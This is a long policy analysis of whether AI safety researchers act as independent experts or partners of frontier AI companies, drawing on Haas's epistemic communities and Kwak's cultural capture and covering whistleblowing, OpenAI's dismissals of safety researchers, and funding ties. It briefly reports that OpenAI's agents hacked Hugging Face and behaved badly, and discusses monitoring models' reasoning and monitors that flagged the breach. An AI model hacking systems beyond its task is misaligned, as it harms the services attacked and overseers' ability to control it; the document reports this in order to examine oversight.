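As in 2023, the White House collected voluntary promises from developers and left possible legislation for later. OpenAI's proposal also has the form of a responsible scaling policy, since developers would need safeguards before they moved to a higher level of ability. If all the leading companies joined, it would address Anthropic's main reason for abandoning its promise to pause, that a careful company loses by stopping alone. But competitors that agree to hold back their products could violate antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's approval.

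The people proposing rules have changed more than the ideas have. In 2023 evaluators at ARC Evals designed the scaling policy, and researchers from universities and policy institutes helped write the paper that linked regulation to computing power. In 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed the measure, and a scientist at OpenAI's closest rival gave a prominent reply. METR still analysed the evidence, but it used figures that OpenAI had chosen to release.

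It is too early to conclude that auditors have replaced the safety community. The accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could hire an organisation such as METR. Accounting firms are interested too, and EY's assurance business was advising boards by early November in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). Desai argues that companies need both kinds of expertise, because technical evaluators understand how models behave and attack, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. A company that hired only an accounting firm could learn that its staff had followed every procedure without learning what its model could do.

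## Whether safety researchers acted as independent experts or as partners

Safety researchers helped write the companies' policies, advised governments on the same subject and tested models for both. Whether governments got independent expert advice or the industry's view depends partly on how free these researchers were to disagree with the companies.

### Haas's epistemic communities

*Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), by the American political scientist Peter Haas, sets out the standard account of how experts come to influence governments. Officials who face a technical problem they don't understand turn to specialists, who explain what causes it and which responses might work. In the process, the officials work out what they want. The specialists' influence lasts longer if some of them take jobs in the agencies that carry out the policy. One of Haas's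 cases was the atmospheric scientists whose warnings about the ozone layer helped bring about a treaty against the gases that damage it.

Haas called such a network an epistemic community if its members had recognised expertise and shared four things:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help
- standards for judging whether a claim is true
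- a policy aim to which they apply their skills

He also suggested a way to tell these experts from an interest group. The experts would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on.

The four criteria concern what the experts believe and not who employs them, so a group could meet all four and still depend on the companies it gives advice about.

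### A study of how the field grew

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) argues that people worried about AI catastrophe form an epistemic community. Shazeda Ahmed wrote it with four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They analysed how the community recruits members and produces knowledge through web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

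Ahmed and her colleagues found that recruitment and research in the AI safety community reinforce each other. A student might join a university reading group, discover the community's forums, take a job at an AI company to reduce the danger from AI, and read safety papers on those forums in the evenings. Forecasts of powerful AI make the work seem urgent, and prizes draw newcomers to questions that the sponsors think important. The researchers conclude that the community's moral convictions and claims to knowledge have merged, so no one can assess the claims without understanding the culture behind them. They also argue that members now work in so many companies, universities and policy organisations that the community will keep its influence.

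The study describes this community closely but doesn't compare it in depth with others, such as the researchers who study discrimination by automated systems. Many academic fields have prizes, career networks and favourite questions, so it's hard to tell how unusual AI safety is. The study defines such a community more loosely than Haas does, based on shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It shows that members hold jobs in influential places, which is weaker evidence of influence than showing that a government changed a rule on their advice.

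### The safety community against the four criteria

Safety researchers largely share the same values. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. A colleague, Samuel Marks, said the most senior employees were the most concerned, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

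These values are narrower than the word "safety" suggests. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find that safety researchers and organisations talk about the field in ways that exclude some research aimed at reducing harm from AI, partly because many of them define the field by catastrophes that future systems might cause.

The community is divided on causal beliefs. Most members agree that nobody has a reliable way to make very capable models do what their developers intend. Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". But members disagree about whether a careful company makes disaster less likely by building such models before a careless one does, or more likely by speeding up the race. Haas's model requires agreement on this kind of question, because the answer determines which policies would help.

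Safety researchers are weakest on standards of evidence. The ozone scientists could measure chemicals in the atmosphere and publish in established journals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that safety researchers, by building their own intellectual ecosystem, avoided academia's problems and perhaps gave up some of its strengths. Nobody can check Hubinger's 10% as a chemist can check a measurement. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, found that the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe. This shows that the worry extends well beyond the safety community, but the survey only records opinions. Tests of what models can do now, such as the Zero Energy network, are much firmer evidence, at least when somebody outside the company can run them.

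Members also share some policy aims. Nearly all of them want developers to test for a short list of severe dangers, and by Nolan's count more than 1,300 employees of rival companies signed the July 2026 petition on slowing AI development. But members have disagreed since 2023 about whether scaling policies were a step towards a pause or a substitute for one.

The safety community therefore fits Haas's model only in part. His test of whether experts would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their beliefs is also hard to apply, because the community's main belief is about a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and a year without one doesn't refute it.

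### What people in different positions could know and say

"The safety community" also lumps together people in very different circumstances.

| Position | What they could know | What they could say | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of developers | Unreleased models, internal warnings and failed tests | Opinions about risk, but few confidential details | Jobs, shares, and influence over the next model |
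| Evaluators that need access, such as METR | Whatever a developer agrees to show them | Their findings, within the terms of access | Access to the next model |
| Grant-funded policy institutes | Published documents, and what insiders tell them | Nearly anything, including criticism of developers | Grants, and a hearing from companies and officials |
| Government testers | Models without their safeguards, if the developer consents | Official findings, if their superiors agree | Access, budgets and political support |
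| Campaigners who reject scaling | Published documents and leaks | Anything | Credibility with legislators |

The people who knew the most about frontier AI were generally the least free to discuss it. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very powerful AI, cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Campaigners for a halt to AI development could speak freely but had no way of finding out what OpenAI's next model could do.

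These differences hardly mattered while everyone wanted the same thing, such as a first safety policy or a new test, but they did matter when a company's interests conflicted with a researcher's judgement.

### The right to warn

In spring 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, left the company. Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had quit by 18 April after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly. OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their equity. *OpenAI exodus* reports that Kokotajlo refused and gave up equity that was 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would release former employees from the agreements.

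On 4 June, current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

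Thirteen people signed, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously, while some of the former employees gave their names.

OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). But OpenAI ran both, and the letter had asked for a way to reach people outside the company. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, gave OpenAI credit for changing its agreements but warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", quoted in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

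*OpenAI 8 the right to warn* relays the account of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who said OpenAI had dismissed him over a safety memo he had shared with outside researchers for comment. OpenAI considered some of the memo confidential, and the 2026 dispute was about a similar issue.

### Speaking out after leaving, and sometimes before

Former employees have been more willing than current ones to oppose a company on matters that cost it money. In 2025 Hilton, Kokotajlo and others asked officials and a court to stop OpenAI from carrying out a restructuring that would end its nonprofit parent's control. Fortune noted that OpenAI had to complete the restructuring that year to secure all of a $40 billion funding round.

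A departure alone is weaker evidence, because people leave jobs for many reasons, and reporters and companies sometimes disagree about what happened. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026, weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

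Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". His resignation was unusual because two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what he wrote. One of them, Hubinger, added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

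Current employees at Anthropic could evidently say in public that their employer's product might kill everyone, which few industries would tolerate. But a general warning reveals no confidential information, and it fits Anthropic's own argument for staying in the lead. A harder test of employees' freedom to speak would have been if Hubinger or Marks had told an outsider about a particular model that the company was about to release.

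### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute.

Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI had let two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators wider access to the company.

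Korbak, a safety researcher, said OpenAI told him, only orally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni, another researcher, was working with other companies on commitments to keep models "monitorable", meaning that people can follow their written reasoning well enough to catch misbehaviour. He said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property.

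Wang's case had no obvious connection with METR. OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company had given her access for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. They add that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to an internal memo, the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also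 said each researcher had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a later letter from twenty House Democrats, which said OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. Disappearing messages could be a way of hiding leaks, but they are also a common privacy setting, and nobody has published what the messages said.

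The two accounts are closer than they first appear. If the mishandling went "beyond" the work with an outside group, some of it presumably concerned that work, which is roughly what Korbak says he heard. The dispute is over whether he broke a clear rule. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that the company was still developing them during an unprecedented investigation. OpenAI could settle much of this by identifying the rules and the alleged breaches. Until it does, readers have no good reason to accept either side's description of its own motives.

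A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and being a safety researcher doesn't excuse leaking them. But even if OpenAI had good grounds, the timing and the lack of explanation probably made other employees more cautious. The researchers' letter describes former colleagues as afraid to speak.

METR, whose dealings with Korbak were at the centre of the dispute, declined to comment to NPR. This may have been ordinary discretion, since organisations often stay out of each other's personnel disputes. If METR hoped for the wider access that Altman had promised, it also had a strong reason to keep quiet.

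### The argument over working with the companies

Supporters of partnership argue that nobody can assess a danger they aren't allowed to see. The Hugging Face investigation is good evidence for this. No law required OpenAI to open its records, yet METR and Redwood saw them and told the public how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. Campaigners who refuse to deal with the companies could not have found this out themselves. But this kind of access lasts only as long as the company allows it. METR and Redwood called the investigation "brief", and their technical contact lost his job about a month after the report.

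Partnership also puts experts where developers make decisions. Two OpenAI employees gave the safety warnings that executives brushed aside before the hack, saying the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Constantin reports, from the Democrats' letter, that the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. In late October OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the incident, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The two employees had apparently identified a real and fixable weakness, but their warnings made no difference because the decision belonged to people with a release schedule to meet.

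The third argument for partnership is that people who understand the companies write rules that companies can follow. Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests support this argument, but its abandoned promise to pause suggests that the most burdensome rules may not last.

Opponents of partnership think it used up talent and attention that could have gone into stricter public rules. They add that legislators who start from a company's document will mostly consider options the company would accept. This can happen even if everyone is sincere, because a company has little reason to keep paying for policy research that would seriously hurt its business, and its employees can work that out without being told. The objection applies much less to technical work, since developers also want their models to do what they intend.

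Some safety researchers looked to the companies themselves for a remedy, though these cases can't show what they would have achieved elsewhere. The right-to-warn letter asked companies to adopt four principles voluntarily. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak and colleagues addressed their recommendations to its safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside groups. Their letter didn't ask any legislature to require these things. They may have written to the people who could act soonest, but doing so still showed trust in a company that they thought had dismissed them on a pretext.

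Kokotajlo gave up most of his family's wealth, and Coxon left one of the world's most valuable companies, so opponents go too far if they conclude that safety staff put the companies first. These people lacked protection. An employee who speaks out and leaves becomes independent, but knows less and less about what the company is building.

On this evidence, safety researchers inside the companies worked as partners who sometimes dissented, though those who did usually lost their jobs or were already leaving. Evaluators such as METR had more control over their findings than over their access to models. Policy institutes and campaigners had more freedom, but they depended on the other groups for most of what they knew about unreleased models. Governments seeking advice could therefore find very few people who were both well informed and free to disagree.

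California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or somebody inside the company with the power to act. The law could have included outside evaluators such as METR but didn't, so it may not protect an employee who takes the same concern to one of them.

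## Cultural capture: shared careers, funding and outlook

Cultural capture is a kind of influence that the people it affects may not notice. James Kwak, an American law professor, used it to explain why US bank regulators sided so often with banks before the 2008 crisis, even when nobody had corrupted them.

### Kwak's account of the bank regulators

*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) begins with a 1992 lawsuit by Barbara Smiley of California against Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the federal office that supervised Citibank proposed a rule classifying late fees as "interest". That meant the fees were subject only to the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, and Citibank won in the Supreme Court. The office could argue that sparing banks fifty different sets of fee rules would make credit cheaper. Kwak asks why disputed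 arguments like this kept winning.

The first of the three channels he proposes is group identity. People trust members of their own group more, even when an experimenter has formed the groups arbitrarily. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank, where an employee of the bank's regulator was also present. A bank executive mistook the employee for one of the bureau's staff and introduced himself, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

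The second is status. In one experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their results in a trivia quiz, and other participants then offered the stars more money. Regulators had better reasons to be impressed by bankers, who were rich and could cite Nobel-winning economists whose mathematics the regulators might not understand.

Relationships also matter, because people find it harder to act against someone they meet regularly. Kwak quotes a blogger who attended a meeting at the US Treasury where the only material benefit on offer was cookies. The blogger left feeling more sympathy for the officials there and concluded, "I have been corrupted, a little."

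Officials who have come to identify with bankers won't change sides for a better offer, as a bribed official would, and they may not know where their beliefs came from. Honest persuasion relies on argument and evidence, so it should work just as well coming from a stranger with no prestige. In practice, identification and honest persuasion mix, because prestige makes a plausible argument easier to accept.

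Cultural capture is hard to prove. Kwak thinks that in most cases nobody can show it decided the outcome, and in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) he recalled that the hard part was telling it apart from "plain old ideology". *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) describes some unusually direct evidence he found later. A lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission had wanted to pursue senior executives at Goldman Sachs, but the head of the team favoured leniency and described the people they investigated as "good people who have done one bad thing". Even with this evidence, Kwak accepted that the agency might have lost the broader case.

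Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where officials resemble the people they regulate and know them socially, where the industry has high status and a social purpose, and where the issues are very technical. Frontier AI meets all these conditions. But most safety researchers have no power over companies, so any capture of these researchers affects the rules mainly when governments take their advice or hire them.

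### Careers and group identity

Singer and colleagues' report on California's law, published on 10 November 2026, lists thirteen writers and five advisers. Notes beside six of the names give each person's new employer.

| Contributor | Where they did the work | New employer |
|---|---|---|
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment | Anthropic |
| Dean Ball | Foundation for American Innovation | OpenAI |
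| Stephen Clare | Independent | Coefficient Giving, a funder of safety research |
| Alasdair Phillips-Robins | Carnegie Endowment | Coefficient Giving |
| Michael Chen | University of Oxford | California Office of Emergency Services |
| Marta Ziosi | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Ada Lovelace Institute |

Cuéllar's move is the most striking because he was one of the three scholars whose advice to Governor Newsom helped shape SB 53, and he now works for a company the law regulates. Chen joined the state office that receives the companies' incident reports.

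None of this shows that anyone's advice was slanted. According to the notes, Cuéllar and Ball finished their work on the report while still at their earlier employers, and twelve of the eighteen contributors have no such note. But the notes don't give the dates when job talks began, so readers can't tell whether anyone hoped to join a developer while advising on how to regulate it.

People have also moved between OpenAI and the government institutes. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI before he joined the American institute, as had Jade Leung before she joined the British one, and Jasmine Wang left the British institute for OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky has ties of nearly every kind. He is married to Anthropic's president, used to work at Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), and once sat on OpenAI's board. Anthropic hired him without announcing it, as Fortune (2025) reported.

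The shared identity is older than most of these moves. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the safety community. Many came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and came to treat AI as one of the most neglected risks. Outside researchers would often have been dealing with people from the same circle when they worked with Anthropic.

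Kwak draws a contrast with the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose recruits tend to want to protect the environment. This sets them apart from the industrial companies they regulate. Safety researchers also enter their field to prevent harm, but this sets them apart from Anthropic much less, because Anthropic's founders said they had the same aim.

Group loyalty can also work against an employer. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that OpenAI employees' political donations diverged from their leaders' and lined up with Anthropic's.

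The evidence on status is thinner. When Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, seven named cultural capture through status as a way that companies influence US policy, while 15 named agenda-setting. Their opinions were about policy in general, so they are weak evidence about safety researchers. Companies can also lose status. Kwak told ProMarket that he thought cultural capture had become less prevalent in finance, and some safety researchers have stopped admiring Anthropic. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed".

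### Who pays for safety work

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the largest funder of nonprofits working on AI safety. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched Coefficient Giving, and their fortune has supplied most of its money, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* explains. Good Ventures held $7.94 billion in assets in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*.

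Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's earliest investors and a non-voting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, a New York Times article reposted by Matrice Jacobine (2026), reports that in early 2025 the couple transferred their stake to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

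The transfer deals with the couple's private gain, but it doesn't settle how the money will be used. If the nonprofit pays for safety research, the field will have more to spend when Anthropic's shares rise. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because they don't know which nonprofit it is.

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 could greatly increase the field's dependence. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a stake worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of equity with stock. Much of this money will probably go to causes such as global health. Even so, a 10% change in the share price would change the value of the founders' pledge alone by about $11 billion,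 which is more than the little over $8 billion Coefficient has directed to all its causes since 2014.

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the companies' market value. Her example is Redwood Research, one of the two groups that OpenAI brought in after its models hacked Hugging Face. Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient, whose chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI have both listed. Coefficient also had close links to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, so a suspicious reader could worry that Redwood would be too harsh on OpenAI as easily as too lenient, though nothing published suggests either.

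The new money can't explain what safety groups did between 2023 and 2026, since many Anthropic employees aren't allowed to sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. But the prospect of the money may already affect behavior. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Jeff Kaufman, a director at a biosecurity group, planned his giving on the belief that his donations were worth more before the Anthropic money arrived. Transformer disclosed that Kaufman had donated to its publisher. If donors are already adjusting, charities that hope to receive the money may be too, perhaps by being more careful about what they say.

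### Did everyone assume that development would continue?

Scaling policies, capability thresholds and risk reports all make sense if companies keep building stronger models and somebody checks them along the way. In 2023, safety researchers who worked with developers mostly assumed this would happen, at least in the proposals they brought to governments. Oliver Habryka was among those who wanted limits on computing power instead.

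By 2026 the assumption had much less influence. In June, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. On the day of Anthropic's share sale, Moskovitz said that Anthropic and every other frontier developer should slow down. That day, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to autonomously build more powerful AI. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic two months earlier, spoke to them.

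So closeness to the companies did not make a slowdown unthinkable. It may have delayed the demand for one by a few years, but the belief that no government would have listened in 2023 may also have contributed to the delay.

Capture is even less likely to explain the field's narrow focus on catastrophe. Many safety researchers worried mainly about catastrophe before Anthropic existed, and they brought that worry into the company. This makes it less likely that developers encouraged the focus to draw attention away from discrimination by systems already in use, as critics could suspect.

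### Evidence that would show capture

Heims and Moxon (2024) set a demanding standard for proving cultural capture in *Mechanisms of regulatory capture*, which traces how the British drug regulator handled Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 after researchers found that it raised the risk of heart attacks. Politicians and newspapers had blamed capture. To show cultural capture, Heims and Moxon looked for evidence that officials shared the industry's way of thinking, dismissed or sidelined critics because of it, and then based their decision on the company's position. They found elements of this sequence, but not a strong degree of capture.

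They also note that three common kinds of evidence are not enough to show capture: that an industry had the opportunity to influence a regulator, that the regulator had reasons to be receptive, and that the decision suited the industry. The job moves and grants described above are evidence of opportunity and perhaps of reasons to be receptive.

*Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reviews 39 studies. Under its definition, regulators are culturally captured only if they are biased towards the views of the companies they regulate and marginalise other views. The paper sets out 33 behavioural indicators of this, but nobody appears to have applied them to frontier AI.

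| Sign of capture | Data that exist | Data that are missing |
|---|---|---|
| A person's views shift after a move | Public writing from before and after | Dates of job talks; a comparison with similar people who stayed put |
| Researchers leave awkward questions unasked | Published work; foundations' tax filings | Rejected grant applications; ideas that people never proposed |
| Someone makes a concession that the evidence doesn't explain | Drafts of bills and successive company policies | Emails and notes from the negotiations |

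Karnofsky's case shows how hard the first of these is to interpret. He promoted conditional pauses in 2023 and, once at Anthropic, led the rewrite that dropped the company's promise to pause. His position seems to have shifted after he joined the company, but he was already married to its president in 2023, and some of his reasons don't depend on his job. The two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI who came to view the rewrite more favourably worked outside the company, and honest persuasion or a shared culture would explain their change of mind equally well.

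Concessions are also hard to interpret. SB 53 may have lost its independent audits because legislators deferred to the companies or because they feared a second veto, and the record that might settle the question isn't public.

### Three replies

If people with similar views fill the companies, the think tanks and the grant-makers, an official can consult all three and still hear much the same opinion. Defenders of these ties can say that people moved because they already agreed with their new employers, which is probably true of many. That is a good defence of an individual accused of bias, but it is less reassuring to a government seeking a range of advice.

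Influence also ran from the safety community into the companies. Evaluators designed the framework behind Anthropic's first scaling policy, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This argument against cultural capture was more convincing in 2023. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown.

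The third and best reply is that people with close ties to developers have repeatedly opposed them. For example, some employees of frontier AI companies backed SB 1047, which most developers disliked. In October 2026, safety advocates criticised Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill, as *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than no law at all, because it would have displaced so much state law. METR, which had advised on Anthropic's first policy, also questioned the methods behind one of the company's risk reports.

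A thoroughly captured community would not behave like this. The ties may still have narrowed what people proposed, especially in 2023 and 2024, when relations were warmer and governments were choosing their approach. The public evidence makes this suspicion reasonable but does not prove it.

### Disclosure, cooling-off periods and public money

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Singer and colleagues set a decent example with their notes, though dates would make them more useful. Funders have more to improve. Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate grants to disclose certain close relationships, but it defines a conflict of interest in terms of an individual's private interests. That definition could exclude a nonprofit's own Anthropic shares, which may matter more than any friendship. Safety groups could fix this by publishing which of their funders hold stakes in developers and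 roughly how large those stakes are. Disclosure helps readers discount a biased view, but it does little to correct the bias itself, since people under cultural capture often can't tell where their beliefs came from.

Kwak suggests barring former regulators from lobbying their old agencies for longer. California could apply such a rule to the office that handles incident reports, and Britain could apply one to its AI Security Institute. A ban on hiring from developers would do more harm than good, because so few other people know how to test a frontier model. Requiring new officials to stay out of decisions about a former employer would do much less harm. Neither the lobbying rule nor this requirement would cover somebody who moves from a think tank to a company, as Cuéllar and Ball did.

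Public funding would do more to address the cause of cultural capture. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for the AI field and more technical expertise inside government. The sums need not be huge, since Redwood's $36 million is far less than the cost of training one leading model. But public money brings political pressure, as the White House's involvement with the American testing centre suggests. Multi-year grants from a body that neither ministers nor companies control would reduce that risk.

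Kwak also considers placing an official devil's advocate inside an agency, though he recognises that criticism alone may achieve little. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Senior figures criticised him sharply, and the Fed did not change its policy. To have more effect, a devil's advocate for frontier AI would need some formal power, such as the right to a written answer before an agency accepts a developer's safety case.

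## Regulatory capture: who shaped the rules and who gained

Critics accuse AI companies of two nearly opposite kinds of regulatory capture, which need different evidence. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He complained that the company wanted strict rules that start-ups couldn't afford to follow. Birhane and colleagues argue that companies have mostly tried to weaken or evade regulation.

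### What a charge of capture has to prove

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a demanding test for capture. An industry must have deliberately and repeatedly turned a regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges this should offer an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, show that policy moved away from that interest, and show that the industry's deliberate actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

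Influence alone isn't regulatory capture, because a company may persuade officials of something true or want a rule that also benefits the public. Wei and colleagues add that a bad policy isn't capture if companies did nothing to bring it about.

Scholars have often accepted weak evidence of regulatory capture. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the federal railroad commission, because he expected it to adopt the railroads' view. Historians have repeatedly cited his letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one lawyer expected. George Stigler, the economist who formalised capture theory, held that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). He wanted researchers to infer a law's purpose from who gained by it. But every regulation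 benefits somebody, so researchers who look for winners will nearly always find some.

Stigler worried mainly about rules that keep new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss call the opposite problem "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken rules below what the public interest requires. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new system, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good.

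The most disputed part is whether capture requires intent. According to the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026), Sacks later accepted that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, but said its approach was capture "regardless" because it created barriers for newcomers. Motive makes little difference to a start-up that can't afford to comply. But if intent doesn't matter, any safety rule with a fixed cost could count as capture, even one that every company opposed.

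### Seventeen experts on how companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed their experts in January and February 2024, before any US state had enacted a frontier AI law. The experts came from government, research and civil society, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
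| Agenda-setting | Steer debate towards some problems and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials and meet them privately | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or guide researchers who may influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical or business success | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money or other benefits | 4 |
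| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Agenda-setting is the most relevant channel of regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues cite Anthropic's scaling policy and the White House pledges as examples of companies promoting their own practices. Some experts worried that such announcements set the agenda for regulation, though Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

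Asked what a captured outcome would look like, most experts described weak rules or none at all. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, duties that fall on a model's users instead of its developer, and reliance on self-regulation. Some also feared that regulation would pursue certain goals at the expense of others.

Only three discussed market competition, and one of them thought that barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to codify what they already did, which would spare them new costs while competitors had to catch up. That describes Anthropic's position on SB 53 the following year fairly well.

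Most of the experts interviewed did not think that companies had captured US policy. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they had no common standard for judging whether a policy served the public. The sample wasn't random, and the interviewer showed people a list of channels of influence before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. The number of experts who named a channel also can't show how much that channel changed a law.

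### What 249 instances of capture mechanisms can show

Birhane and colleagues looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They used their own list of 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, avoiding or breaking the law, and influence on knowledge and public debate.

Twenty-five of the articles came from a private forum where experts had been sharing stories about capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The researchers started with 24,629 search results, kept only those from Reuters, narrowed them to 181 that looked relevant and credible, and sampled from those.

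| | Expert forum | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances of capture mechanisms | 79 | 170 |
| Articles mentioning lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles mentioning the revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no mechanism | 0 | 11 |

The most common mechanisms involved influencing public debate, followed by avoiding or breaking laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. In 49 articles, the researchers also found arguments that served to justify capture. The most frequent argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

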